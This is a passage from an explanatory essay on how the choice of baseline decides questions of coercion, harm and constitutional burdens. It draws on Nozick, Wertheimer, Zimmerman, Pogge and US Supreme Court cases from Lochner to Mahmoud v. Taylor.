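| The owner will skip the beating in return for a task | Offer | Threat | Threat |
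| The usual supplier adds a condition | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| A stranger proposes the same exchange | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| The boater demands money where rescue is routine | Threat | Threat if there is a duty to rescue, otherwise offer | Threat |
| The boater demands money where people usually pass by | Offer | Threat if there is a duty to rescue, otherwise offer | Threat if there is a duty to rescue, otherwise offer |

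Since people prefer the situation they rank higher, the rule amounts to

b = the higher of the predictive and the moralised baseline, in the recipient's own ranking.

Under Nozick's rule, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than under at least one of two baselines, the expected course of events and the rightful one. When the baseline for property was the best feasible arrangement, every arrangement failed the test. Nozick's rule avoids that result because the baseline can be only one of those two situations.

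The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed letting them control every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that employees would like their wages without working and customers would like free electricity. If those preferences set the baseline, an employer who says he will sack people for shirking is coercing them. This gives Nozick a reason to restrict the choice to two baselines. Even then, the recipient's state of mind can reverse the verdict. An addict who wished his supplier had never sold him anything would prefer the moralised baseline, and the supplier's same proposal would then be an offer.

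There is also more than one predictive baseline. In the handout's example, a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira for a year suddenly raises its price by much more than inflation. This seems at most a bad offer, but measured against the shop's past conduct it is a threat, because a customer who refuses goes without bread she would normally have bought for 10 lira. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, suggests that what the customer could do for herself can matter more than what the seller usually does. If she can buy cheaper bread next door, the new price is merely unattractive. By the same reasoning, the addict has received a threat only if he can't easily find another supplier.

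### Wertheimer's case for the moralised baseline

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) does not use the predictive baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces someone only if it meets two conditions. It must threaten to make her worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and it must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. Both conditions require moral judgement. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, illustrates the second condition with a man who may damage a car to stop someone cutting off his arm, but may not kill to stop someone trampling his flowers.

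This account gives a clear answer in the slave's case, since nobody may beat him, and in the addict's, provided he has no right to the drugs. It also explains why an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces an employee, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. A predictive baseline can also distinguish these two employers in a decent firm. But if the boss has always made sexual demands and always sacked the women who refused, a woman who refuses should expect dismissal, so the demand no longer counts as a threat on the predictive baseline. On the moralised baseline it is still a threat, however long the abuse has gone on.

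Wertheimer built his account by studying how American and other common-law courts decide disputes about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures. People in these disputes often cite coercion to show that an agreement does not bind them. Defenders of moralised accounts point out that pressure often invalidates consent only when it is wrongful. For example, if a homeowner accepts a low price for her house because her creditors are lawfully demanding payment, the sale is still valid.

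The moralised baseline does less well with coercion that people consider justified. When a police officer tells an armed man "drop the gun or I will shoot", the officer may be acting lawfully, and the man has no right to keep pointing the gun. If coercion has to be wrongful, the officer has not coerced him. Yet political philosophers ask when the state may coerce people, which would be a pointless question if coercion were wrongful by definition. Zimmerman takes an example from Daniel Lyons that does not involve the state. A donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. Even if we assume that his demand is just, and though he owes the college nothing, he still seems to be coercing it.

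### Can an offer be coercive?

The dispute matters most for wages. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson argued that workers without capital have no choice about selling their labour, and are therefore coerced. Nozick replied that a worker who must work or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone whose decisions left him with those options acted voluntarily and within their rights.

Zimmerman thinks this reply changes the subject. Socialists and defenders of the market both took themselves to be arguing about freedom, and both thought that coercive wage bargains would count against capitalism. If Nozick is right, they first have to settle whether capitalist property is just, and then it hardly matters whether anyone calls the bargain coercive. Zimmerman also thinks that the moralised baseline misidentifies what is wrong with coercion. On that baseline, the slave-owner's proposal is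 wrong because he already has a duty not to beat the slave. But coercion seems wrong because it makes people less free, by forcing on them a choice that they strongly want not to face. To the possible objection that the owner's duty itself rests on the slave's freedom, Zimmerman replies that this explains why the beating is wrong, but not why the coercion is.

He instead uses a predictive baseline throughout and gives up the claim that only threats coerce. The slave-owner makes a genuine offer, but a coercive one. An offer is coercive, on this account, if the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from some other feasible situation and the person making the offer actively prevents him from being in it. It doesn't matter whether the owner enslaved the man originally, as long as he now stops him from leaving.

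One of Zimmerman's examples has two factory owners on an island. A kidnaps Q from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and next day offers him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. B had no part in the kidnapping but makes the same offer. Zimmerman holds that both exploit Q and only A coerces him. Similarly, a boater who comes across a drowning man and demands his life savings is exploiting him, whereas one who threw him in, or who secretly removed the lifejacket from his boat beforehand, is coercing him. These verdicts don't change with what boaters usually do, and they don't require anyone to decide whether there is a duty to rescue. (Zimmerman thinks the drowning man's promise is probably void in every version.)

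In Cohen's example of the two farmers, suppose B is as good an organiser as A. B takes A's job at 11 bushels, although he could have had 16 if he had enclosed the land before A did. That situation was feasible, B prefers it, and A's enclosure keeps him out of it. So if five bushels is a large enough difference, A's job offer is coercive by this test, even though Nozick thinks A is within his rights. Zimmerman concedes that thresholds like this are vague. For example, he cannot say whether it is coercive to threaten to throw ink on someone's $200 blazer unless he pays $199.

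An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article sent him two cases that suggest rights cannot be left out altogether. Q needs a car to earn a living. In one case, P steals Q's car and offers to return it if Q does something moderately disagreeable. In the other, Q stole the car from P, who owns many, and years later P takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases P has removed Q from a situation that Q strongly prefers, so the prevention test gives the same result. The only important difference is who owns the car. Many people will think that P coerces Q only in the first case, which would mean they are using a moralised baseline. Zimmerman says his intuitions about P reclaiming his own car are not definite, and that some intuitions may have to yield to the better theory.

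### The circularity charge

The main objection to the moralised baseline is that it makes an argument circular when used to defend the rights it depends on. A defender of private property might argue that property is just because it rests on voluntary exchange, while redistribution requires coercion. A critic points out that the police will drag a trespasser off private land. The defender answers that this does not coerce the trespasser or reduce his freedom, because he had no right to be there. On a moralised baseline that is correct, since the trespasser would have stayed outside if everyone had respected the owner's rights. But this answer assumes that the owner has the right to exclude him, so the defender can't then use the absence of coercion as evidence for that right.

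Cohen made this point about freedom. If a man wants to camp in someone else's garden and the police will stop him, he is not free to camp there, whoever owns the garden. Enforcing property doesn't restrict freedom only if "freedom" means freedom to do what one has a right to do. Cohen observes that on this definition a justly imprisoned murderer has lost no freedom. His argument shows that someone who defines freedom by rights cannot defend property simply by saying that it protects freedom. It does not show that private property is unjust, since a restriction of freedom may be justified.

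In terms of the four inputs to a verdict, a moralised baseline is itself calculated from the principles:

baseline = g(rights).

People who disagree about rights will therefore also disagree about the baseline. Nozick and a socialist who thinks land belongs to everyone can both accept "do not coerce", use a moralised baseline, and apply the principle without making a mistake. The socialist can still conclude that whoever fences a field coerces the people outside it, while Nozick concludes that people who tear down the fence coerce its owner.

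Kiener also reports the charge that a moralised account makes the concept of coercion redundant. If coercing someone means threatening to violate her rights, anyone who knows what her rights are already knows what is forbidden. The concept is redundant for working out what is forbidden, but coercion also affects what happens afterwards. We can learn from a list of property rights that a robber may not take a woman's car, but not whether a contract of sale she signed at gunpoint binds her.

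The natural reply to the circularity charge is to define rights first and then use them to define coercion. A libertarian can start with self-ownership, add a theory of how people acquire things, and then define coercion as threatening what people own, which is not circular. Courts do roughly the same when they decide whether someone signed a contract under duress, because the law of property and contract has already settled who was entitled to what. Wertheimer's account works best in such disputes.

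However, if coercion is defined by rights, "do not coerce" can no longer help to show which rights people have, and the theory of acquisition must determine those rights on its own. Nozick's theory of acquisition depends on the Lockean proviso, which needs its own baseline, so the choice of baseline moves back to property.

Critics of libertarianism can argue in a circle too. Lowe gives the example of Jonathan Wolff, who objected that Nozick's system lets some people accumulate so much wealth that it limits the effective rights of others. Wolff may be right, but his argument relies on positive rights to be provided with things, which libertarians reject from the start. Cohen's argument about the garden is less open to this objection, because it mainly concerns what a defender of property is entitled to infer from his own definition.

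Another way to avoid the circle is to appeal to a case. Lowe adapts one from Cohen in which a castaway washes up on an island, close to death from thirst. Jenny, who lives there, will fetch him food and water only if he becomes her slave for life, on terms he would barely prefer to dying. He agrees, and escapes after six months. Jenny's proposal makes him better off than he would be without her help, and if she has no duty to rescue him, it also makes him better off relative to the moralised baseline. Her proposal is therefore an offer, and a libertarian who thinks people may sell themselves into slavery has to say that he violated her property rights by escaping. (For libertarians who don't think so, Lowe suggests changing the terms to some years of indentured servitude.) Most people will judge that he did nothing wrong, and they can do so without first adopting a rival definition of freedom.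 As Lowe says, however, a counterexample shows only that something in the theory is wrong. Here it could be the absence of a duty to rescue, the idea that people may sell themselves, or the test for coercion.

### Do rich countries harm the global poor?

The principle "do not harm" also needs a baseline, and its verdicts depend heavily on which one we use. Many people think they have a strict duty not to harm strangers and only a weak duty to help them. They also think rich countries do not cause poverty abroad, and they conclude that they owe the global poor little more than charity. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, calls this view libertarianism for short. The philosopher Thomas Pogge tries to refute it without asking anyone to accept a stronger duty to help. He grants that the duty not to harm is the strictest, but argues that rich countries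 violate it by imposing a global order of trade rules, loans and resource rights that predictably keeps people poor.

Whether the present order counts as harmful depends on what we compare it with. The philosopher Mathias Risse considers comparisons with an earlier time and with two versions of a world without the present order. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge replies to Risse and instead compares the present order with a feasible one that fulfills human rights.

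| Compared with | Does the present order harm the global poor? |
|---|---|
| An earlier time | No, judging by average income and life expectancy |
| A world without the present order | Nobody knows, according to Risse |
| A feasible order that meets human rights | Yes, according to Pogge |

Risse favours the comparison with an earlier time. Human life has become much longer and richer on average over the last few centuries, and he concludes that the global order deserves credit for this. Pogge answers that we can't tell from averages how the poorest have fared. By World Bank figures, 2,497 million people lived on less than $2 a day in 1987 and 2,505 million in 2004. But the world's population grew in those years, so the poor fell from 50 to 39 per cent of humanity. Even with the earlier time as the baseline, one still has to decide whether to use the number of poor people or their share of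 the population. Risse mainly evaluates how whole societies have done since the system of territorial states emerged in the fifteenth century, while Pogge focuses on individuals and on the rules that today's rich countries have shaped since about 1980.

A world without the present order could mean one in which people never left a Lockean state of nature, or one in which Europeans never conquered the other continents. Risse thinks both comparisons are too speculative to support any conclusion. Pogge is happy to agree, because his own argument does not use them. If nobody can say how the poor would have fared without European conquest, then the rich cannot defend themselves by saying that the poor would have been just as badly off. (What descendants of the conquered might be owed in compensation is a further question.)

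Pogge's own baseline is a just order, which he holds must be designed to fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. The present order harms the poor, on his view, in so far as they are worse off than anyone would be under a just one. He estimates that they need an extra 1 per cent of the world's product for secure access to basic necessities. To show how strong their claim is, he imagines a world with our distribution of income whose inhabitants have only just come into existence. There, the poor plainly have a better claim to that 1 per cent than the rich have to take 80 per cent rather than 79. But this will not persuade someone who accepts Nozick's theory of property, which says that people are entitled to their holdings because of how they acquired them. The imagined world has no history of acquisition, so on that theory nothing in it could entitle the rich to their share.

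To argue that history makes no difference, Pogge compares global poverty to American slavery in 1845. Even if the proportion of slaves in the population had been falling, and slaves were eating better and being whipped less often, a slave's claim to be free would have been no weaker. Risse accepts this but thinks slavery differs from global poverty because the law gave black people an inferior status, the perpetrators were an identifiable group, and slaves and citizens lived in one society. Pogge replies that the rich countries' influential elites are identifiable too, and that Risse himself describes the world as a single global society. On legal status, Pogge imagines a law that makes anyone who fails to repay a debt a hereditary slave. This law would single out no race, but improvements in the slaves' treatment would still not justify it.

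The parallel is a good argument against judging whether an institution is just by comparing it with an earlier time. It works for the same reason as Nozick's example of the slave-owner, who can hardly defend himself by pointing out that today is better than yesterday. But in both slavery cases everybody agrees on what the slave is entitled to. Pogge and his opponents disagree about whether the poor are entitled to an order that secures their basic needs, so the parallel cannot settle their dispute.

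Patten presses this point by asking what a just global order would contain. It might consist of fair rules, under which rich countries stop protecting their markets and subsidising their farmers while requiring poor countries to open theirs. Even a libertarian would find it hard to deny that slanting the rules in one's own favour harms people. To see how much harm this baseline would reveal, Patten starts from 18 million poverty-related deaths a year and uses the subtraction

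harm = deaths under the present order − deaths under the baseline.

If fair rules would reduce yearly deaths from poverty to 2 million, the present order kills 16 million people a year, and ending that harm would nearly end such deaths. Patten thinks this is not credible. Governments of poor countries could still neglect their citizens under fair trade rules, just as rich democracies often neglect their poorest citizens. If fair rules would reduce the deaths only to 12 million (an invented figure), the harm is 6 million deaths. Pogge then has to say either that the rich owe the other 12 million nothing except charity, or that they have a duty to help, the idea he wanted to do without.

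Alternatively, a just order might be one in which nobody avoidably falls below a minimum standard of living. On this baseline, all 18 million deaths count as harm if they are all avoidable, and ending harm would by definition end severe poverty. But Patten objects that "do not harm" would then include a demanding duty to protect people from poverty, so it would no longer be a modest principle that libertarians already accept.

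In his reply to Risse, Pogge claims that minor changes to a few features of the global order would prevent most severe poverty. If true, this would make the harm large even on a modest baseline. But the claim is empirical, and Patten complains that Pogge's book offers almost no sustained evidence about causes. The verdict also depends on which changes count. For example, Pogge proposes a Global Resources Dividend, under which governments would pay part of the value of the natural resources they use or sell into a fund for the poor. The dividend counts as help if the baseline is a world with fair trade rules, but refusing to pay it counts as harm if the baseline is an order that meets everyone's basic needs.

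Patten also notices a possible circle in Pogge's book, much like the one in arguments about coercion. Pogge judges whether an institution is just partly by whether it causes poverty or merely fails to prevent it. If we can tell what an institution causes only by comparing it with a just one, then justice and causation each depend on the other. Pogge's human-rights standard avoids this because it judges an order by whether it fulfils human rights as far as it reasonably could, without first settling who caused what. But applying the standard then requires an account of which human rights there are. If they include a right to basic necessities, the argument works, but libertarians who recognise only rights against interference will reject its first step.

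## Constitutional rights: burden or withheld benefit?

Philosophers can leave a baseline unsettled, as Nozick did with the Lockean proviso, but judges have to decide cases. In American constitutional law, they must often decide whether the government has burdened someone's right or only declined to help her exercise it. Most rights in the US Constitution limit what government may do to people but don't require it to provide anything. So a government that fines people for going to church needs a very strong justification, while one that declines to pay their bus fare there needs hardly any. To tell a burden from a withheld benefit, a court must compare the person's position with what it would have been had the government done nothing, and lawyers have argued for a century about what counts as doing nothing.

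### What a government does when it leaves the market alone

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923) attacked the idea that a government which only protects property and enforces contracts leaves people free from coercion. He was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that protecting property just means stopping non-owners from using force against owners. Hale answered that the law also forbids non-owners from using property peacefully without the owner's consent. Someone who eats another person's peanuts breaks the law, even if he uses no force, unless the owner agrees, perhaps for five cents.

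The same rule has larger effects on a worker who owns nothing and would rather not work for anyone. Property law forbids him to eat any food without its owner's permission, even though no law forbids eating in general. He can't grow his own, because in a settled country all the land is owned too. To make enough goods to live on, he would need machinery, which also belongs to someone. Hale concludes that property law coerces him into working for an employer.

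Hale argues that workers also coerce employers by threatening to withhold their labour, and that any wage above subsistence is mostly what employers pay to avoid this. *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay by a critic of this argument, reports that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both quote Hale today to indict capitalism. But Hale insists that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, so they need a further premise. He also says that handing a factory to public officials or a union would not change the total amount of constraint exercised with the government's help, only who exercises it.

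Hale also anticipated the circularity charge that Cohen later made against libertarians. A driver who demands a thousand dollars from a pedestrian before he will brake seems to be making a threat, as does a boater who has a duty to rescue but demands payment first. But if coercion means demanding something in return for not breaching a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, so Hale preferred to use the word without moral judgement.

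If Hale is right about property, a legislature that limits working hours is replacing one set of enforced rules with another, so a court can't object merely that the government has stepped in where it was previously absent. The court may still have good reasons to use the old rules as its baseline, such as that people have made plans based on them, but it has to state them.

### The bakers and the chambermaid

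In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that banned bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the Court held 5–4 that the limit violated liberty of contract, which it found in the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. States could restrict contracts to protect health, safety or morals, but the majority did not believe this law was really about health, and it did not accept strengthening the bakers' bargaining position as a sufficient reason.

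In an influential 1987 article, *Lochner's Legacy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained this by arguing that the Justices treated the common law of property and contract as the neutral starting point. Against that baseline, a limit on hours takes from employers and gives to workers, so it looks like favouritism. The pattern is clearer in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), where the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia. The majority described the wage as a compulsory payment by the employer to support a poor person for whose poverty he had no particular responsibility.

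In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), the Supreme Court reversed the comparison. Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid in Washington State, sued her employer for the difference between her pay and the state minimum of $14.50 for a 48-hour week. The Court upheld the minimum and overruled *Adkins*. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that taxpayers have to make up the difference when employers pay less than a living wage, and that the community need not provide "what is in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

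Suppose a chambermaid needs $14.50 a week to live on, the hotel pays her $12, and public relief covers the other $2.50. (The $12 and $2.50 are invented figures.) A legal minimum of $14.50 takes $2.50 from the hotel if the baseline is the wage they agreed on, but if the baseline is a wage that covers her needs, the hotel's low pay takes $2.50 from the taxpayers. Hughes's comparison is no more neutral than the one in *Adkins*, because it depends on the assumption that the employer, not the public, should meet her living costs. A hotel owner could instead use Spafford's baseline, which is what would have happened if the hotel had never existed. If the chambermaid would then have been out of work and living entirely on relief, the hotel saves the taxpayers $12 a week.

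David Bernstein, a historian of the *Lochner* period, argues in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003) that Sunstein is wrong about what the judges believed. He denies that they regarded the common law as part of nature or were trying to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. He also denies that the Court abandoned *Lochner* because it realised it had mistaken government inaction for a neutral baseline.

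The cases give him some support. In 1917 the Court upheld New York's compulsory workers' compensation scheme, which replaced the common law of employers' negligence. That is hard to explain if the Justices thought legislatures could not change the common law. In *West Coast Hotel*, Hughes offered the subsidy argument only as an additional consideration, after arguing that a legislature may protect women's health and offset their weak bargaining position.

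In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) concedes that his article "was not a work of legal history" and calls Bernstein's an extremely valuable addition. But he thinks Bernstein says too little about which purposes the Court allowed states to pursue. He maintains that the Court's narrow view of those purposes was closely connected with its use of the common law as a baseline.

Sunstein and Bernstein could both be partly right, because a judge can use the common law as a baseline without thinking it natural. She may think it fair, or be used to it. Bernstein's first point therefore does little to weaken the claim that the Court used this baseline, though it counts against Sunstein's explanation of why. The 1917 case is a bigger problem for Sunstein, since it suggests that the Court did not use the baseline consistently.

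### Benefits with conditions

As governments began to pay for more things, the same problem arose over the conditions they attached. In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, dismissed the complaint of a policeman whose city had fired him for political activity. Holmes said the man might have a right to talk politics but had no right to be a policeman. The general argument is that a government's greater power to refuse a benefit altogether includes the lesser power to grant it on conditions. Baker, in *The Prices of Rights*, describes a related defence that compares a conditional offer with a world where the state offers no benefit at all. Someone who receives the offer is no worse off than in that world, because she can turn it down. This is Nozick's test for an offer, with the absence of the programme as the baseline.

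The Supreme Court has often rejected this reasoning. Under its doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it had no duty to provide. *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) concerned Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist whom a South Carolina textile mill had dismissed because she would not work on Saturday, her Sabbath. The state then refused her unemployment benefits on the ground that she had turned down suitable work. The Court ruled in her favour, comparing the pressure on her to a fine for Saturday worship.

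The Court reached the opposite verdict in *Harris v. McRae* (1980). Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, paid the costs of childbirth, but Congress had barred federal money for most abortions, including many that doctors considered medically necessary. At the time, the Constitution protected the choice to have an abortion, a protection the Court withdrew in 2022. By five votes to four, the Court held that the funding ban did not burden this right, because it left a poor woman with at least as much choice as she would have had if Congress had paid for no health care at all.

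Sullivan complains in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* that the Court assumed this baseline without arguing for it. The ban left poor women no worse off than they would have been with no funding, but worse off than they would have been with funding for all medical needs. Someone could equally have told Mrs Sherbert that she was no worse off than if South Carolina had never set up unemployment insurance.

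The Court tried to distinguish the two cases. It said that a serious question would arise if Congress withheld *all* Medicaid benefits from a woman because she had had an abortion, and that this would resemble what happened to Mrs Sherbert. The cases do differ, since the women in *Harris* lost only the payment for the abortion, while Mrs Sherbert lost money she would have used for rent and food. But the no-funding baseline can't explain why this difference matters. A woman who lost all her Medicaid would also be no worse off than if Congress had paid for no health care. The Court can count her loss as a penalty only if it treats the rest of her Medicaid as already hers.

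### History, equality and prediction

Kreimer (1984), in *Allocational Sanctions*, proposed three baselines for deciding whether a condition is a threat or merely an offer. They are history (what the person had before), equality (what the government gives others in a similar position), and prediction (what the government would do if it could not attach the condition). The table applies them to both cases.

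| Baseline | *Sherbert* | *Harris* |
|---|---|---|
| History | No burden, if she had never drawn benefits | Burden compared with 1975, when Medicaid paid for abortions; none compared with 1964, before Medicaid existed |
| Equality | Burden compared with Sunday worshippers; none compared with others who refuse Saturday work for personal reasons | Burden compared with women who choose childbirth; none compared with women who pay for their own abortions |
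| Prediction | Burden, if the state would have kept its unemployment insurance | Burden, if Congress would have kept paying for other care |

A historical baseline depends on the date chosen, just as the value of Schmidtz's reef did. It also favours people who received the benefit before the state imposed the condition, so a state could avoid the objection by attaching its conditions to every new programme from the start.

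Whether a law treats people equally depends on whom they are compared with, and the Justices in *Sherbert* disagreed about the comparison. The majority noted that South Carolina law protected workers who objected to working on Sundays. Justice Harlan, dissenting, replied that the state denied benefits to everyone who was unavailable for work for personal reasons, such as a parent with no one to look after the children on Saturdays. Both comparisons are accurate. The majority's is more persuasive if the Constitution gives religious reasons special protection, but that is a claim about the right and does not follow from equality alone.

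Prediction gives the clearest answer in *Sherbert*, because it is hard to believe that South Carolina would have abolished unemployment insurance to avoid paying a few Sabbath-keepers. But it has the same defect as the predictive baseline for the drowning man. Under this test, a legislature hostile enough to a religious minority to close the whole programme rather than pay its members imposes no burden by denying them benefits, while a less hostile legislature does.

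Sullivan thinks the search for a baseline is hopeless here. The Constitution permits most welfare spending and requires almost none of it, so a recipient has no normally or morally expected course of events to measure from. "In a world without baselines," she writes, "coercion cannot be tracked." Her argument is convincing about what recipients are owed but less so about what they can expect, since welfare programmes run for decades and are usually predictable. She also objects that coercion is too narrow a test. The First Amendment, for example, protects speakers from rules that merely discourage them.

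Another approach is to ask whether the condition relates to the purpose of the benefit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Court rejected a demand that a couple let the public walk across their beachfront land in return for a building permit. It suggested that a demand for a public viewing spot on their land would have been acceptable, since protecting the view could have justified denying the permit. Sullivan objects that the public would occupy the couple's land either way.

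She would instead ask how a condition distributes power. On her account, constitutional liberties keep the state out of certain private choices, require it to treat people who choose differently even-handedly, and stop it from making people who depend on public money a lower class of rights-holders. The abortion cases fail on all three counts. An example with invented prices helps show how this differs from asking whether a woman is worse off.

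| Public funding | She pays for childbirth | She pays for an abortion | Abortion minus childbirth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2,000 | $400 | −$1,600 |
| Childbirth only | $0 | $400 | +$400 |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The third column shows the dispute in *Harris*. When the government funds only childbirth, an abortion costs her $400, the same as with no funding and $400 more than with funding for both. The last column shows that this policy makes abortion more expensive relative to childbirth than either of the other two policies does. So people who disagree about the baseline can still agree that Congress shifted the financial incentive toward childbirth.

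The Court never denied this. It had already held in 1977 that a state may prefer childbirth to abortion and spend its money accordingly. Sullivan thinks the right required the government to be neutral between the two choices, while the majority thought it only forbade the government to put obstacles in a woman's way. They disagree about the principle itself, and this kind of disagreement is familiar in constitutional law. *Finding Rights Specifically* (Safranek and Safranek, 2007) argues that whether judges describe a liberty broadly or narrowly has decided several of the most controversial cases.

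Baker thinks the Court's decisions are more consistent than its explanations. She examined 23 cases about public assistance, beginning with *Sherbert*, and concluded that the Court had tacitly applied one test in nearly all of them. Under this test, the Court overturns a condition only if people who can't earn a living must pay more to exercise a right than similar people who can. This would explain *Harris*, because a woman with a job pays for her abortion too. It would also explain *Sherbert*, because a worker with Saturdays off can keep the Sabbath without giving up her income. The test is an equality baseline with self-supporting people as the comparison group. Baker offers it as a description of what the Court does. It would need more defence as a standard of fairness, since paying $400 for an abortion is a much bigger sacrifice for a woman on Medicaid than for a woman who supports herself.

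### What precedent settles

Lawyers have no agreed theory of conditional benefits, but courts still rule on them. Moreland's *Germaneness and Religious Liberty* (2023) notes that the doctrine is widely regarded as a muddle, and that the leading casebook on law and religion mentions it only three times, in passing. *Carson v. Makin* (2022) concerned a programme in Maine, where over half of the rural school districts have no secondary school of their own (Helfand, 2023). The state paid private-school tuition for families in those districts but excluded religious schools. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion penalised religion, which is true if one compares religious private schools with secular ones. The dissenters compared the programme with the secular education that public schools provide, and saw no penalty.

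In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents in Maryland objected on religious grounds to storybooks with gay and transgender characters and wanted to take their children out of lessons that used the books. The school board's defenders could say that the parents had lost nothing compared with a world without public schools, because they remained free to choose private school or home schooling. The Supreme Court sided with the parents at a preliminary stage, treating public education as a benefit that the government may not offer only to parents who accept a burden on their religion.

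These decisions are easier to reconcile with *Harris* if each right has its own baseline. Helfand argues that courts should judge conditions on religious exercise by the ordinary rules of the Free Exercise Clause, without a separate doctrine of conditions. If that clause requires equal treatment of religion, it follows that religious schools should be compared with secular ones. The abortion right, as the Court understood it in 1980, required no equal treatment, so the Court in *Harris* could use no funding as the baseline. But these are moralised baselines, and a judge who reads either right differently will choose a different baseline.

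Who imposes the condition can also matter. Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026), in *Executive Conditions*, distinguish conditions that Congress writes into a statute from those that the executive branch adds on its own. The argument from the greater power is much weaker for conditions the executive adds. If Congress has already set money aside for a purpose and given an agency no discretion to refuse it, the agency never had the greater power to withhold the money, and recipients can reasonably treat having it as the baseline.

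Precedent reduces indeterminacy. After *Harris*, a trial judge with a similar case had to use no funding as the baseline, whether or not she agreed with it. She could give a definite, predictable verdict, but only because a higher court had chosen, by a single vote, between two accurate comparisons. But precedent can change. In June 1936, relying on *Adkins*, the Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum wage for women. In March 1937, the same nine Justices upheld Washington's. A judge ruling on such a law in each of those years would have had to give opposite verdicts, although the Constitution had not been amended in between.

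## When the facts change and the principles do not

Nobody in Elsie Parrish's case disputed what the hotel had paid her. The Justices disagreed about what the Constitution allows and what to compare her wage with. People can also agree on the principle and the baseline but reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the facts. This usually isn't a problem with the principle, but it is when the principle depends on a fact that nobody can discover or that may not exist.

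### Does the market leave everyone above the baseline?

Nozick believes that a free market will not push anyone below his proviso's baseline, usually read as a world in which nobody had appropriated anything. He adds that if governments had not acted illegitimately in the past, people would find this possibility no more interesting than any other logical possibility, and he calls this "an empirical historical claim". If w(i) is person i's welfare in a market society and b(i) is her welfare in the world without appropriation, he needs it to be true that

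w(i) ≥ b(i) for every person i.

The word "every" makes this a strong claim. Average income can rise a hundredfold while one person falls below her baseline, and the proviso protects her too.

Nozick addresses this case in a footnote about the French socialist Charles Fourier, who argued that civilisation owed people a guaranteed minimum because it had deprived them of the liberty to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick thinks this goes too far, and that society owes compensation only to people for whom civilisation was a net loss. On the invented scale used for the peanut farm, where life on open land is worth 10, a homeless man at 12 has no claim, but at 8 he has a claim to 2 points. Nozick usually objects that redistributive taxation takes what people are entitled to. But if the man is at 8, owners hold their property on condition that someone makes up his 2 points, so a tax for that purpose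 would be collecting a debt.

In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), the philosopher Widerquist and the anthropologist McCall compare the most disadvantaged people in modern states with members of small stateless societies, such as the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari and the Inuit. They accept that life in most such societies is extremely hard, but argue that the least advantaged people today are worse off than they could reasonably expect to be without a state or private ownership of resources. A seminar notice from Progress in Political Economy lists the very poor, socially isolated people and victims of modern diseases as examples. In the book's last chapter, *Implications*, Widerquist and McCall keep the Lockean proviso as a moral principle and argue only that existing societies do not satisfy it.

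One could object that foraging can feed only a small fraction of the people now alive, so most of them would never have been born in a world without farms and states. Widerquist and McCall ask what people could "reasonably expect", so they compare two kinds of life rather than two possible histories of one person. A defender of Nozick might reject this comparison, but he would then have to say what b(i) is for someone who would not have existed. Nozick's own claim about the market also depends on that value.

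Widerquist reports that the argument divided audiences of philosophers. Some agreed that the evidence refuted the theories. Others did not dispute the evidence but denied that the theories relied on such claims. Nozick can't easily give the second answer, since he says he is making an empirical claim.

According to BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, the book concludes that a basic income would be the best remedy. This is closer to Fourier than to Nozick, because a basic income also goes to people far above the baseline. Its supporters would need a further reason for paying everyone, such as the difficulty of identifying each net loser. The website Natural Rights Libertarian also arrives at a guaranteed minimum, but by dropping the test of net loss. It argues that owners owe a safety net to innocent people in need because the system of private property was imposed on them without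 their agreement. That is a new principle, and it would support the payment regardless of what anthropologists discover about foragers.

Daskal (2010), in *Libertarianism Left and Right, the Lockean Proviso, and the Reformed Welfare State*, suspects that poverty in the United States would be enough to refute Nozick's factual claim, though his main argument changes the baseline. In his dispute with the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack, the principle stays fixed. Mack's version of the proviso forbids people to use their property in ways that severely disable others from using their own labour. Mack thinks we can presume that a reasonably well-functioning market satisfies this condition, because markets generally give people more ways to use their labour. Daskal accepts that they generally do, but points out that some people still spend years looking for work without finding any. He concludes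 that libertarians should support welfare programmes that require recipients to work and also help provide the jobs.

None of this counts against the proviso itself, but its dependence on facts has a drawback. O'Hanlon (2006), in *Sustenance, Opportunity, and the Minimal State*, argues that owners can never be sure of their titles because the proviso still applies as conditions change, and that this uncertainty makes the stable and efficient market Nozick expected less likely.

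### Undoing past wrongs

Nozick's theory justifies a person's holdings by their history. She must have acquired them justly from nature or received them by a just transfer from someone entitled to them. Since much actual property has conquest, slavery or fraud in its past, the theory also needs a principle of rectification, which requires people to put such wrongs right.

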